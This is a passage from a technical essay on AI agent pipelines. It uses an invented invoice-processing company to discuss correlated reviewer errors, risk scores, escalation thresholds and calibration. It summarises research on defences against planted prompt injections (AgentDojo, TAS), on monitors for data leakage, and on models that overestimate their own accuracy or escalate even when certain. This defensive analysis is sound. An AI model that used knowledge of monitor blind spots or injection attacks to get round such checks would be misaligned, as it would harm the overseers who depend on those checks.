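Soffer and colleagues varied who the peers were, not how confident they sounded. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) comes closer to the question of a confident colleague. Models were more likely to choose a peer's answer, right or wrong, when a label gave that peer authority. Peers who agreed with each other were also more effective at misleading models that had started out right than at correcting models that had started out wrong. *CONCAT* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which larger models, and models with confident first answers, resisted peer influence more, but notes that most of those experiments used rigid set-ups with unanimous or tightly controlled peers.

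The invoice pipeline has one analyst instead of seven peers, so the rates would differ, but its risk agent always reads the analyst's conclusion before forming its own. The company could have the risk agent record a judgement from the documents before seeing the summary. If the two then disagreed, *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* recommends treating that as a reason to look again rather than following the majority.

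### Different models, same summary

Suppose the company buys its analyst from one developer and its risk agent from another, but the risk agent still reads only the analyst's summary. For 20 of 100 bad invoices, the fault isn't visible in the summary, as with the misread contract price. The risk agent catches 90% of the faults it can see, so it misses 8 of the 80 visible faults and all 20 hidden ones, or 28 in total.

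If a second reviewer is a different model reading the same summary, and its errors on the visible faults are fully independent of the first reviewer's, both will miss an average of 0.8 visible faults plus the 20 that the summary doesn't show, or 20.8 in total. Their misses have a correlation of 0.64, even though the models have no weakness in common. Singh and Pawar's auditors were in a similar position because they had no access to the correct figures.

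In the opposite case, the reviewer uses the same model as the risk agent but compares the invoice with the purchasing department's price list and order records. We assume the worst case for the model, in which it again misses all eight visible faults it missed the first time. We also assume it catches 90% of the 20 concealed faults, because the price list does not depend on the summary.

| Second reviewer | What it reads | Faults that both miss, out of 100 |
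|---|---|---|
| None | – | 28 |
| Different model | The same summary | 20.8 |
| Same model | Price list and order records | 10 |
| Different model, independent errors | Price list and order records | 2.8 |

With these invented rates, a new source prevents more misses than a new model. A new model would help more if the summary concealed fewer than about 9% of the faults, because the model's own weaknesses would then cause most of the misses. The calculation also slightly underestimates the second model, which might flag €105 as suspect without seeing the contract because the part never sells at that price.

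The sources must be independent too. If the pipeline had saved €105 as the agreed price after an earlier payment, that record would be a copy of the mistake. The same model could also repeat the mistake if it read the blurred contract again. Provenance helps because it can show that two apparently separate records came from the same page.

### When a correlated check is worth its cost

The second check still removes some errors as long as the reviewing agent's errors are not perfectly correlated with the first agent's. Asking one model the same question several times, as some systems that screen for self-harm do, can also remove random slips, but it leaves consistent misreadings in place. The company has to decide whether the second check removes enough errors to justify running it.

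In the original example, the risk agent misses two of the day's ten bad invoices and flags 50 of the 990 sound ones. Suppose a second reviewer has the same rates and can only refer cases, so it cannot spoil a summary. Running it costs €20 a day, each extra referral costs €5 of the clerk's time, and the clerk stops every bad invoice that arrives. If the correlation is the same for misses as for false alarms:

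| Correlation | Extra bad invoices caught per day | Extra false alarms per day | Cost per bad invoice caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 47 | €166 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 24 | €178 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 5 | €278 |

The cost per catch rises slowly with correlation because a reviewer that repeats the first one's misses also repeats its false alarms. If the average loss is €3,780, even the check with a correlation of 0.9 pays for itself. But if most faults are duplicate bills for €100, even the independent check costs more than it saves. The check should also be compared with other uses of the money. For example, a program that looks up prices may catch overcharges that no reader of the summary can see.

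The larger risk is that managers assume the checks are independent when they are not. They would expect two such checks to let through 0.4 bad invoices a day, and might relax the clerk's reviews accordingly, but at a correlation of 0.5 the checks would let through 1.2. To test for independence, the company could plant 100 known faults and count how many both checks miss. It would expect about four if the checks are independent and 12 if the correlation is 0.5. It should plant the faults in the invoices and contracts before the analyst reads them, because faults planted in the summaries would not test whether the checks catch the analyst's misreadings.

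## Risk scores: what the number measures

The third premise of the argument for conditional escalation is that the risk score tracks harm. If the score used to choose which cases reach the clerk measured something else, such as the size of the invoice or how hard it was to read, even two fully independent reviewers would not help the invoice company.

On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, which lists the definitions in the EU's AI Act, risk is the probability of harm combined with the severity of that harm. The definition leaves open how to combine them. The usual way is to multiply:

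risk = p × c

where p is the chance that an action causes harm and c is the size of the loss if it does. The result is the expected loss, the average the company would lose per case if it met the same case many times.

Suppose the company receives a €400,000 machine invoice that matches the contract, order and delivery note. It also receives an €8 stationery invoice with a barely legible supplier number and a 40% chance of being wrong. If the machine invoice is certainly correct, its risk is zero, whatever the amount. The risk of the stationery invoice is 40% of €8, or €3.20. Scoring by amount alone would send the clerk the machine invoice, and scoring by doubt alone would send the stationery invoice, though neither is worth much of the clerk's time.

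But real certainty is rare. If the machine invoice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, its risk is €40, more than twelve times that of the stationery. The order of the two invoices therefore depends on the difference between 0% and 0.01%, which disappears if the risk agent rounds to whole percentages.

### Confidence, uncertainty and difficulty

An agent's confidence is its estimate of the probability that its answer is right. It helps estimate p but not c, and even for p it is an incomplete guide. For example, the analyst may be right that an invoice matches its contract, but the payment may still go to a thief who has taken over the supplier's email account.

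Uncertainty can come from the data, such as a blurred scan, or from the limits of the model. A better scan removes only the first kind. Difficulty is different from uncertainty. A 60-page contract with a price formula is difficult, but the analyst may still read it correctly. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of whether agents act safely when a task contains a risk, varies both how severe the risk is and how hard it is to detect.

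A published "risk score" may measure a model's confidence that something is risky rather than how much harm it could do. The defence in *Trust No Tool* (2026) rejects an agent's tool call if its risk score is too high. The score is the probability a model gives to the label "high risk" rather than "low risk". This suits the defence's purpose of separating malicious calls from harmless ones, but it would mislead as a measure of risk, because a petty fraud given a 95% probability of being "high risk" would score higher than a ruinous one given 55%.

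A single number can also hide whether the likelihood or the severity of a risk is large. A grading scale in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the same grade, 1, to "Likely Mild Risk" and "Possible Severe Risk". Similarly, a 10% chance of losing €1,000 and a 0.1% chance of losing €100,000 both multiply out to an expected loss of €100, but a clerk could settle the first by checking a document, while a manager might want to see the second regardless. The risk agent should therefore pass on p and c as well as their product.

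An agent that has both numbers may still not act on them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models could often state their uncertainty accurately, yet behaved as if mistakes hardly mattered, even when the penalties were severe. It is safer to let ordinary code multiply the numbers and apply the rule.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used simulated agents that take 20 actions per run to test whether multiplying helps. Each method ranked the actions and sent the highest-ranked ones to the strongest check available, and all methods used the same amount of computation.

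| Actions ranked by | Runs with a severe failure | Average harm per run | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.8% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence | 4.4% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Both multiplied | 5.8% | 0.120 | 12.6% |

Ranking actions by probability times consequence gave the least harm overall. Ranking by consequence did better on severe failures, as expected, because the researchers defined severity by consequence alone. Both methods also sent about twice as many actions to a person as ranking by probability did, which accounts for some of their benefit. Zhang and colleagues assumed how well each check works (for example, that a person's approval removes 96% of failures), so the simulation compares ranking methods and does not predict results in a real company.

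### Fixed rules

The simplest way to produce a risk score is to write rules for it. In the business software that Pan and Hou describe, each tool has a base level of 0 (low), 1 (medium), 2 (high) or 3 (critical). The software adds a level if an action affects more than ten records, crosses from one brand to another, overwrites published content, handles a batch of more than five items or cannot be undone. It subtracts a level if the action affects a single record, and another if it stays within the user's own store. A person must approve any action whose final level is high or critical.

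A medium-risk tool's rating drops to low when it changes one record in its own store. If the tool changes a batch of 12 records belonging to another brand, three rules apply and the rating rises to critical. Anyone can work out the rating in advance, and persuasive wording in an invoice can't change it.

But the rules don't include probability or the amount of money. Suppose the invoice company registered its payment tool as medium risk. An irreversible payment of one invoice by the local store would score 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, or low, whether it was for €8 or €400,000. The company could mark the tool as always needing approval, but then the clerk would receive all 1,000 invoices.

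Pan and Hou's only evidence is the figures they report for their own system. Over four weeks, they counted 23 needless escalations in 1,247 calls that changed data, or 1.8% of those calls. They also report an average escalation rate of 18.3% for such calls. At that rate, about 228 of the 1,247 would have been escalated, so roughly one escalation in ten was needless. In one case, the system stopped a headquarters manager because nobody had given a new role the setting that waives the cross-brand rule.

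The paper does not report how many dangerous calls the rules let through. Its "100% accuracy" for cross-brand escalation means only that the rule fired whenever the brands differed, not that those calls were risky.

### A table of tool risks and the model's own doubt

*Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes a score for agents that request access for an unfamiliar task. The company first gives every tool a risk score. A language model then lists the tools the task needs, combines their risk scores (the paper suggests taking the highest) and estimates its own uncertainty from 0 to 1. If either the combined risk or the uncertainty exceeds its limit, the request goes to a person.

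In one example, an agent responding to a security incident requests permission to change a firewall (risk 9.5 out of 10) and restore a database (7.0). The combined risk is 9.5 and the uncertainty 0.75, both above the example limits of 8.0 and 0.6, so a security analyst has to approve the plan. Another agent requests permission to read sales records (3.0) and post a count to a chat channel (2.0). Its uncertainty is 0.10, and it gets access automatically.

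Because the rule checks risk and uncertainty separately, a dangerous action cannot pass merely because the model's uncertainty is low. However, the rule does not combine the two numbers, so a request with a risk of 7.9 and an uncertainty of 0.59 passes, while one with a risk of 8.1 and an uncertainty of 0.01 goes to a person.

The table is also too coarse for the invoice company. Its payment agent always uses the same bank tool, so every payment has the same tool risk, and the table would refer all of them or none. If it referred none, only uncertainty would distinguish the invoices, and the stationery invoice, at 0.4, would pass too. The company would need separate entries for payments of different sizes.

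Fleming and colleagues suggest estimating uncertainty by running a model several times, or asking several models, and measuring how much the answers differ. If the models share a misreading, their answers will agree and the estimated uncertainty will be low. The paper presents a design with invented cases, reports no experiment, and leaves the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates to future work.

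### A language model as scorer

A language model can judge each action in context, including the amount of money involved. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) combines such a judgement with fixed rules. Its method, TAS, aims to control tail risk, the risk of rare but severe outcomes that an average can hide.

The scorer, gpt-5-mini, places each tool call in one of four bands: low (0 to 0.3), medium (0.3 to 0.6), high (0.6 to 0.85) or critical (0.85 to 1). The band descriptions mostly concern impact, so a score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of harm. The rules calculate a separate cost using features such as the tool's name, whether the action is irreversible and whether it involves personal data or an outside address. TAS combines the score and the rule-based cost into a cost for the step.

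Before the agent acts, TAS draws 200 versions of what the agent might produce, gives each a risk score and takes a weighted average of the 11 highest scores. Suppose that in six of the 200 versions, the payment agent copies an account number from a fraudulent email, which scores 60, and that the other 194 score 1 each. The ordinary average is 2.8, but the weighted average of the top 11 is 33.6. This exceeds the risk budget of 20 for the whole run, so TAS rejects the action and looks for another. If several attempts fail, it ends the run with a safe reply. If a step passes, TAS deducts its score from the budget for later steps.

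The weights matter less than Pan and colleagues claim. Under the weighting function they list, the worst of the 11 versions counts only about 5% more than the mildest, and equal weights would only lower the 33.6 to 33.2. They report that removing the weighting raised the success rate of one kind of attack on GPT-4o from 40.4% to 67.5%, a larger difference than the published settings explain.

The rules would also give ordinary payments extreme scores. An irreversible payment through a tool with "payment" in its name, to a supplier with an outside email address, scores at least 12 × 2.2 × 1.8 = 47.5, more than twice the budget. The amount paid does not affect this score, but the language model can take it into account unless the software has cut it from the shortened text the model receives.

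### What the AgentDojo error rates mean

AgentDojo tests agents by planting an attacker's instructions in the information they retrieve. Pan and colleagues report that with GPT-4o as the agent, TAS flagged 36.7% of benign cases and missed 3.9% of risky ones, while the default flagged 43.3% and missed 47.5%.

For all seven methods in the comparison, the "false positive rate" equals 100% minus the task completion rate reported elsewhere in the paper, and the "false negative rate" equals the share of attacks that succeeded. These numbers are therefore not the scorer's error rates. The 36.7% includes tasks that GPT-4o failed for reasons unrelated to risk. The default figures match those of an agent with no defence, which flags nothing and so cannot have flagged 43.3% of benign cases.

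The results for the whole system are still good. With TAS, the GPT-4o agent completed 63.3% of tasks instead of 56.7%, and the attack success rate fell from 47.5% to 3.9%. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models resist these attacks better. With GPT-5.2, which has since been overtaken too, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without a defence and 1.4% with TAS, while the completion rate hardly changed. The scorer's instructions also include an optional field for the attacker's goal. If the researchers filled it in, the scorer had information that no company would have.

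Pan and colleagues also tested random errors by altering 10% of the scores. The average attack success rate rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%, though the agents completed 59.4% of ordinary tasks instead of 63.6%. Drawing many versions partly cancels random errors like these, but not consistent ones.

### Calibration and rare harms

A risk score is calibrated if harm happens as often as the score predicts. If the risk agent gives each of a large number of payments a 2% chance of harm, about 2% of them should turn out to be harmful. Scores like those of Pan and Hou, or the bands in TAS, can't be read as rates of harm until someone compares them with outcomes.

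*NEXUS* (2026) shows how to calibrate a program that estimates the risk of an agent's plan. Its developers used Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw scores to known outcomes, and reduced the average gap between predicted and actual rates by a factor of about 6.5. They had only 428 synthetic cases and used about 64 of them for testing.

A well-calibrated risk score can still be unhelpful. If 1% of invoices are wrong, a risk agent that gives every invoice a 1% chance of being wrong is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help the clerk decide which ones to check. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, recalibration removed 94.5% of the calibration error, but going back to the raw scores raised the share of runs with a severe failure only from 7.0% to 8.2%.

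Calibration is hard to check for rare harms because there are few cases to count. If no harm occurs in n cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. To confirm that fewer than one in 10,000 invoices like the one for the machine are wrong, the company would need about 30,000 of them, all correct. At one a month, that would take 2,500 years. Pan and Hou checked the calibration of their tools' confidence on 20 tasks, which is far too few to assess it for rare failures.

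Zhang and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with far more data. They wanted to guarantee that the average loss from unchecked actions, on a scale from 0 to 1, stayed below a limit. Their test requires

measured loss + √(ln(K/δ) / 2n) ≤ limit

where n is the number of recorded actions that would go unchecked, K is the number of candidate thresholds (20), and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee is wrong (10%). With 40,000 records, about 25,000 actions went unchecked, and the square root came to 0.010. The true loss was 0.0035, but the lowest limit they could guarantee in every trial was 0.014, four times as high. With 160,000 records it was 0.009. A formula designed for rare events could give a tighter limit, but it would also need many records with known outcomes.

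The company also finds out whether an invoice was correct only if the clerk examines it or somebody complains about the payment. To estimate how many errors go unnoticed among low-scoring payments, it would have to audit a random sample of them.

### How risk builds up over several actions

An agent may take many actions that each look safe enough. If it takes ten independent actions, each with a 2% chance of harm, the chance that at least one causes harm is

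1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%

A rule that refers any action with a risk above 5% would refer none of ten actions that each have a 2% chance of causing harm. If the actions are not independent, the chance that at least one causes harm can be anywhere from 2% to 20%, the sum of the separate chances. *TRACE* (2026) uses this upper limit to show how small risks accumulate over a conversation. Expected losses can be added whether or not the actions are independent. If each harm would cost €500, the ten actions have an expected loss of 10 × 2% × €500 = €100.

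Fleming and colleagues suggest using the highest tool risk as the score, so ten payments score the same as one. They also mention a weighted sum, which would count each payment.

Evidence conflicts on whether a shared budget, as in TAS, helps. Pan and colleagues found that removing the budget raised the success rate of one kind of attack on GPT-4o from 40.4% to 73.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a budget raised the share of runs with a severe failure from 7.0% to 11.8% for the same amount of computing. Once a run had used up its budget, the system checked even harmless late actions, which left less checking for dangerous ones.

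Without its budget, TAS no longer blocked anything, so comparing TAS with and without the budget shows that blocking helps. Zhang and colleagues compared a budget with another way of distributing the same amount of checking. This is closer to the choice a company faces, but they tested it only in a simulation.

*ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead calibrates a score for the whole run, so the score covers accumulated risk directly. This makes rare harms even harder to check, because a run of ten actions provides one record instead of ten. Its developers have not yet tested it on real company traffic.

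Some actions are dangerous only in combination. An agent may be allowed to read a confidential file and to send emails, but it leaks data if it puts the file's contents in an email. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) presents a monitor that tracks the most sensitive data an agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions are reversible. On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, with false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of violations, with false alarms on 38.2% of safe runs.

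The comparison favours the monitor because the labels came mostly from the same kind of rules that the monitor uses. Those rules cannot detect whether an agent removed the confidential parts before sending an email. The type of task alone predicted violations at least as well as the monitor did. All 100 communication runs and 80 of the 100 data-handling runs counted as violations, compared with 6 of the other 157. A rule that flagged every run of those two types, without checking any actions, would have caught 96.8% of violations in the full set and falsely flagged 11.7% of safe runs. The example of the leaked file is sound, but the experiment does not show how much tracking actions improves detection.

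### A low score from a damaged handoff

Every method so far depends on what the scorer receives. Suppose 1,000 summaries state that the price matches the contract, and two of them are wrong because the analyst misread €10.50 as €105. If the risk agent sees only the summaries, it can do no better than give each invoice a 0.2% chance of being wrong. If each error would cost €3,780, every invoice has a risk of €7.56.

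These scores are perfectly calibrated, since two in 1,000 is 0.2%, but they don't show which two files are dangerous. In general, if M is the message and H is everything the analyst read, the best score from the message alone, P(harm | M), is the average of P(harm | H) over all the files that would have produced the same message. A scorer that could read the contracts would give the two bad invoices €3,780 each and the others zero.

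Asking the risk agent repeatedly would not help, because every answer would be based on the same false sentence. Fixed rules could still use the payment amount, but not the contradiction with the contract.

*Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) addresses a similar problem in single agents, where the signs of a harmful goal may be spread over earlier requests and tool results. Its method rereads the whole history before each action. A risk agent in a pipeline could do this only if it received that history. If the analyst read a warning about a supplier's new bank details and left it out of the handoff, the risk agent could not take it into account. The company could not solve the problem by lowering the score limit for referral either, because a limit low enough to catch the two misread contracts would send the clerk all 1,000 invoices.

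## Escalation thresholds: when to act and when to refer

The third premise of the argument for conditional escalation holds only if the score tracks harm and the threshold correctly weighs the downsides of acting against those of referring.

For a single decision, the threshold follows from two costs. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is right, w the cost of a wrong action and c the cost of a review. Referring the case costs c. Acting costs nothing if the action is right and w if it is wrong, so it costs (1 − p)w on average. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)w < c, which is the same as

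p > 1 − c/w

If a review costs €10 and a wrong payment costs €400, the threshold is 1 − 10/400 = 97.5%. An agent that is 96% sure should refer the invoice, because paying it would lose €16 on average. At 99% the expected loss is only €4, so the agent should pay.

The threshold changes with the amount at stake. For the €8 stationery invoice, the formula gives −25%, so no amount of doubt justifies a €10 review. For the €400,000 machine, it gives 99.9975%, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error is worth checking. The company can cover both cases by referring every invoice with an expected loss above €10.

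Chow published the rule in 1970 for classifiers that may decline to answer. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets the cost of an error to 1 and the cost of declining to c, so a program accepts its answer when the probability that it is correct exceeds 1 − c. According to the paper, the program only needs to determine whether the probability is above this threshold, not its exact value.

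### Relaxing the assumptions

The formula assumes that the reviewer is always right, that the company knows both costs and that the agent's confidence is calibrated.

If the reviewer is right with probability q, a referral costs c plus an average of (1 − q)w for the reviewer's own mistakes. Shaikh (2026) derives the resulting threshold, q − c/w, in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, a preprint about agents that hand difficult work to a stronger model. The threshold falls as q falls, so a less reliable reviewer should receive fewer cases. If the clerk is right 95% of the time and the agent is 93% sure, a referral reduces the chance of error by only 2 percentage points. That saves €8 on average, which is less than the review costs.

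Delay adds to the cost of a referral. If d is the harm done while the case waits, the threshold becomes q − (c + d)/w. These are the thresholds for the invoice company:

| Reviewer and delay | Calculation | Refer below |
|---|---|---|
| Always right, no delay cost | 1 − 10/400 | 97.5% |
| Right 95% of the time, no delay cost | 0.95 − 10/400 | 92.5% |
| Always right, €30 late fee | 1 − 40/400 | 90% |
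| Right 95% of the time, €30 late fee | 0.95 − 40/400 | 85% |

In an emergency, the cost of delay can outweigh everything else. Suppose a wrong fix to a failing login service costs €5,000, an engineer's review costs €100, and each minute of waiting costs €95. If the engineer always decides correctly and answers in 20 minutes, the agent should act when it is more than 60% sure its fix is right. If the answer takes an hour, waiting costs more than a wrong fix, so the agent should act no matter how unsure it is.

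Here q must be the reviewer's accuracy on the cases the agent refers, which are probably harder than average. Shaikh simulated a stronger model with the same 90% accuracy on every task. The combined system was therefore right 96.0% of the time, more often than the stronger model alone, but he warns readers to give that comparison no weight.

The agent may also be able to gather more evidence with less effort than a referral takes, for example by checking the price list. In the same simulation, a rule that compared only referring now with finishing the task referred 68% of tasks and got 93.4% right. A rule that also counted the value of further evidence referred 40% and got 96.0% right.

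Companies often don't know w, the cost of a wrong payment. If it is really €4,000, the threshold with a perfect reviewer rises from 97.5% to 99.75%. A company can instead fix the number of referrals. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) limits the share of cases that a program may decline, and *ReDAct* (2026) sets its threshold so that a small model calls a larger one a chosen number of times per task. A fixed number of referrals still implies a cost for errors. If the clerk has time for 58 invoices a day and that puts the threshold at 90%, the company is treating a wrong payment as costing no more than ten reviews.

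If an agent's confidence is miscalibrated, its effective threshold differs from the one that was set. An agent that overstates its confidence by two points will pay invoices that are only 95.5% likely to be right, with an expected loss of €18 each. Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where acting and referring cost the same, the average extra cost per case is at most w times the average error in the confidence. With an average error of two points, that limit is €8 per invoice, nearly as much as it would cost to review every invoice.

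Errors matter most when the agent looks sure. Shaikh simulated such errors by giving some failing tasks the same signals as successful ones. When this affected 30% of the failing tasks, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Referrals also fell, from 47% of tasks to 37%, so a manager who watched only the referral rate might have thought the agent was improving.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats every referral as equally useful. In learning to defer, a program learns from past cases how to answer and when to defer to an expert, taking account of where that expert does well. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) defines the penalty for deferring as the expert's error plus a fee. These are the same two terms as in Shaikh's formula, but the expert's chance of error can differ from case to case. If the clerk is right about 99% of prices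 but only 75% of late-delivery clauses, an agent that is 80% sure of its answer on each should refer the price and decide the clause itself.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, tested this on photographs from 100 categories. Their simulated expert was right 94% of the time on some categories and guessed on the rest. When the expert knew between 30 and 90 categories, their method was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than one that used only the program's confidence. An earlier training method learned never to defer in their tests, because the program's errors on its training examples fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same.

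The method needs records of the expert's decisions on many cases, and those records would be less useful with a new clerk. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to also choose what information the expert should receive. For the invoice company, this could mean learning when to attach the contract.

### "Act or Escalate?"

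*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) measured how eight language models, two from each of four families, choose in practice between acting and referring a case. The models predicted whether guests would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. The study checked these predictions against large sets of recorded human decisions. In a side test on a fifth set, about moral dilemmas, the models referred most cases whether or not an accuracy was stated.

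In the main tests, each case came with a stated accuracy, such as a note that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model first made its prediction and then, in a second message, chose whether to implement it or escalate to a person. Varying the stated accuracy let the researchers separate a model's tendency to act from its estimate of its own ability. They fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates to find the stated accuracy at which the model would escalate half the time.

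The last column below converts this switching point into the cost ratio at which it would be optimal, 1/(1 − switching point).

| Model | Switching point | Cost of an error that would justify it, in reviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
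| Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A switching point above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if it were certain to be right. Model size did not predict caution. The larger Qwen model was 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. These prompts did not mention costs, so no model was wrong to switch where it did. But a wrong payment costs the invoice company as much as 40 reviews, so none of these models would suit it without further instructions. Several models also did not escalate steadily less as the stated accuracy rose, which a single switching point does not show.

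The researchers then removed the stated accuracy and compared each model's new escalation rate with its earlier ones. If a model escalated as often as it had at a stated accuracy of 90%, they took 90% as its estimate of its own accuracy. By this measure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Their average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate (80%) was close to its actual average (78%), but only because large errors cancelled out. It underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments.

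These estimates were inferred from the models' behaviour rather than reported by the models. The note might increase escalation simply by drawing attention to the possibility of error, and a model that escalated less without it would then count as overconfident.

### Telling a model the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju next told two models that a wrong answer costs four times as much as an escalation, which puts the threshold at 75%. They also ran tests in which the models reasoned more before answering. The table shows how often each model made the choice the formula recommends.

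| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No cost statement, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Cost statement only | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning only | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The rows without a cost statement are a weak baseline, because those models could not have known the threshold was 75%. It is fairer to compare the two rows with the statement, where reasoning added 14.9 points for Qwen and 11.3 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini still made the wrong choice in about one case in eight, although the prompt contained both numbers the formula needs. The tests with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, while the others used 250.

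Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio and compared the result with 1. They then tested the model on four sets of decisions, each with three wordings of the costs. It scored 100% in 11 of the 12 combinations and 98.3% in the other. The training had not included one of the four sets, the film preferences.

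But the prompt supplied the accuracy, so the model had learned to read a number and do a short calculation, which ordinary code could do without training. When the researchers removed the number, the score fell to about 84% on the two sets they tested. The model still did the arithmetic correctly but made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%.

Even the 84% score overstates the model's ability, because the right choice is obvious at some cost ratios. At a ratio of 4, where the invented accuracies are close to the threshold, the score was between 48% and 68%. At the invoice company's threshold of 97.5%, a model that always invented an accuracy of about 80% would refer all 1,000 invoices. The experiment shows that a model can learn the rule, but the company would still need a trustworthy probability for each invoice.

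### Setting a threshold from past cases

When an agent's confidence isn't reliable, a company can choose a threshold by testing it on past cases with known answers. The obvious method, taking the lowest threshold at which the accepted cases in the sample are accurate enough, favours thresholds that did well by luck. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, argues that the true accuracy will fall short of the target about half the time. In his tests of models that choose from a list of options, the method fell short of the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations.

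A method called Learn then Test met the accuracy target in all 190. It starts with the strictest threshold that accepts enough cases to test and counts the errors among them. It then calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true accuracy were no better than the target. If that probability is 5% or less, the threshold passes and the method tries the next lower one. It stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. This guarantees that, in at least 95% of possible samples, the accuracy among accepted cases will meet the target.

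To show with 95% confidence that a threshold meets a 97.5% accuracy target, you need at least 119 accepted cases with no errors, because 0.975¹¹⁹ is just under 5%. If there is one error, you need at least 188.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applied the same idea to model judges, which are language models that compare two answers. A cheap judge gives a verdict if it is confident enough and otherwise passes the pair to a stronger one. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict. In one test, the target was 90% agreement with people on which of two summaries was better, with an accepted 10% chance of missing it. With 500 labelled cases for setting the thresholds, the system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials and judged 55.7% of the pairs. Treating GPT-4's confidence as its actual probability of agreeing with people met the target in only 42.0%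 of trials.

Such a guarantee covers the accepted cases as a group, whereas the cost formula applies to each case. Suppose the company pays 900 invoices that are each 99.9% likely to be right and 60 that are each 61.5% likely. The average is 97.5%, which meets the target, but each of the 60 doubtful invoices has an expected loss of €154, and a review costs €10. Since 99% of its invoices are sound, the company could even meet a 97.5% target by paying every invoice without review. It would do better to test the accuracy of invoices just above the threshold, although it would need many more labelled cases to find enough of them.

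### Conformal methods

Conformal methods also use past cases to set a threshold, usually with a guarantee that holds on average. In conformal prediction, the system keeps every answer whose probability is above a cut-off, which is chosen so that the kept answers include the right one in, say, 95% of cases. The system can then act when only one answer remains and refer the case otherwise.

*From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on three models that debated exam questions. All three ended the debate agreeing on a wrong answer in 586 of 4,158 cases, and the rule flagged 81.9% of these. It also flagged 31.9% of their correct unanimous answers. A plain threshold of 95% on the models' combined confidence did nearly as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong agreements and 26.8% of the right ones.

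The 95% guarantee covers all cases together, including those that go to a person. If only half the cases leave a single answer, and all the misses fall among them, the system will be wrong in 10% of the cases where it acts. In the debate study, when the system acted as soon as one answer remained, it was right on only 90.0% of the law questions it settled before the final round. The guarantee also did not cover stopping this way.

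Conformal risk control limits the share of all cases in which the system acts wrongly. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) gives an example with 300 labelled problems and a limit of 6.5%. The threshold may let through at most 18 wrong answers on those problems, and the expected error rate on new problems is then at most 19/301, or about 6.3%. This bound holds on average over possible samples of labelled problems, so the threshold from any one sample may do worse.

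When several reviewers share an error limit, it matters whether errors are counted as a share of accepted cases or of all cases. If a reviewer accepts 10 of 100 cases and gets two of them wrong, its error rate is 20% of accepted cases but 2% of all cases. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the second rate because it can be added across stages, which lets a company give each stage part of the total limit. The paper's main comparison allowed wrong answers in up to 45% of cases, which is far too many for payments.

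### When an upstream agent changes

All these guarantees assume that new cases are exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that shuffling the two sets together would not change the probabilities. A change to an earlier agent can break this assumption even if the invoices and the risk agent stay the same.

Suppose the analyst used to write "price unclear" when a scan was blurred. The risk agent gave those invoices a confidence of 80%, and they went to the clerk. A new version of the analyst always reports a price, so the same invoices now score 99% and the company pays them. The threshold was tested on summaries from the old version.

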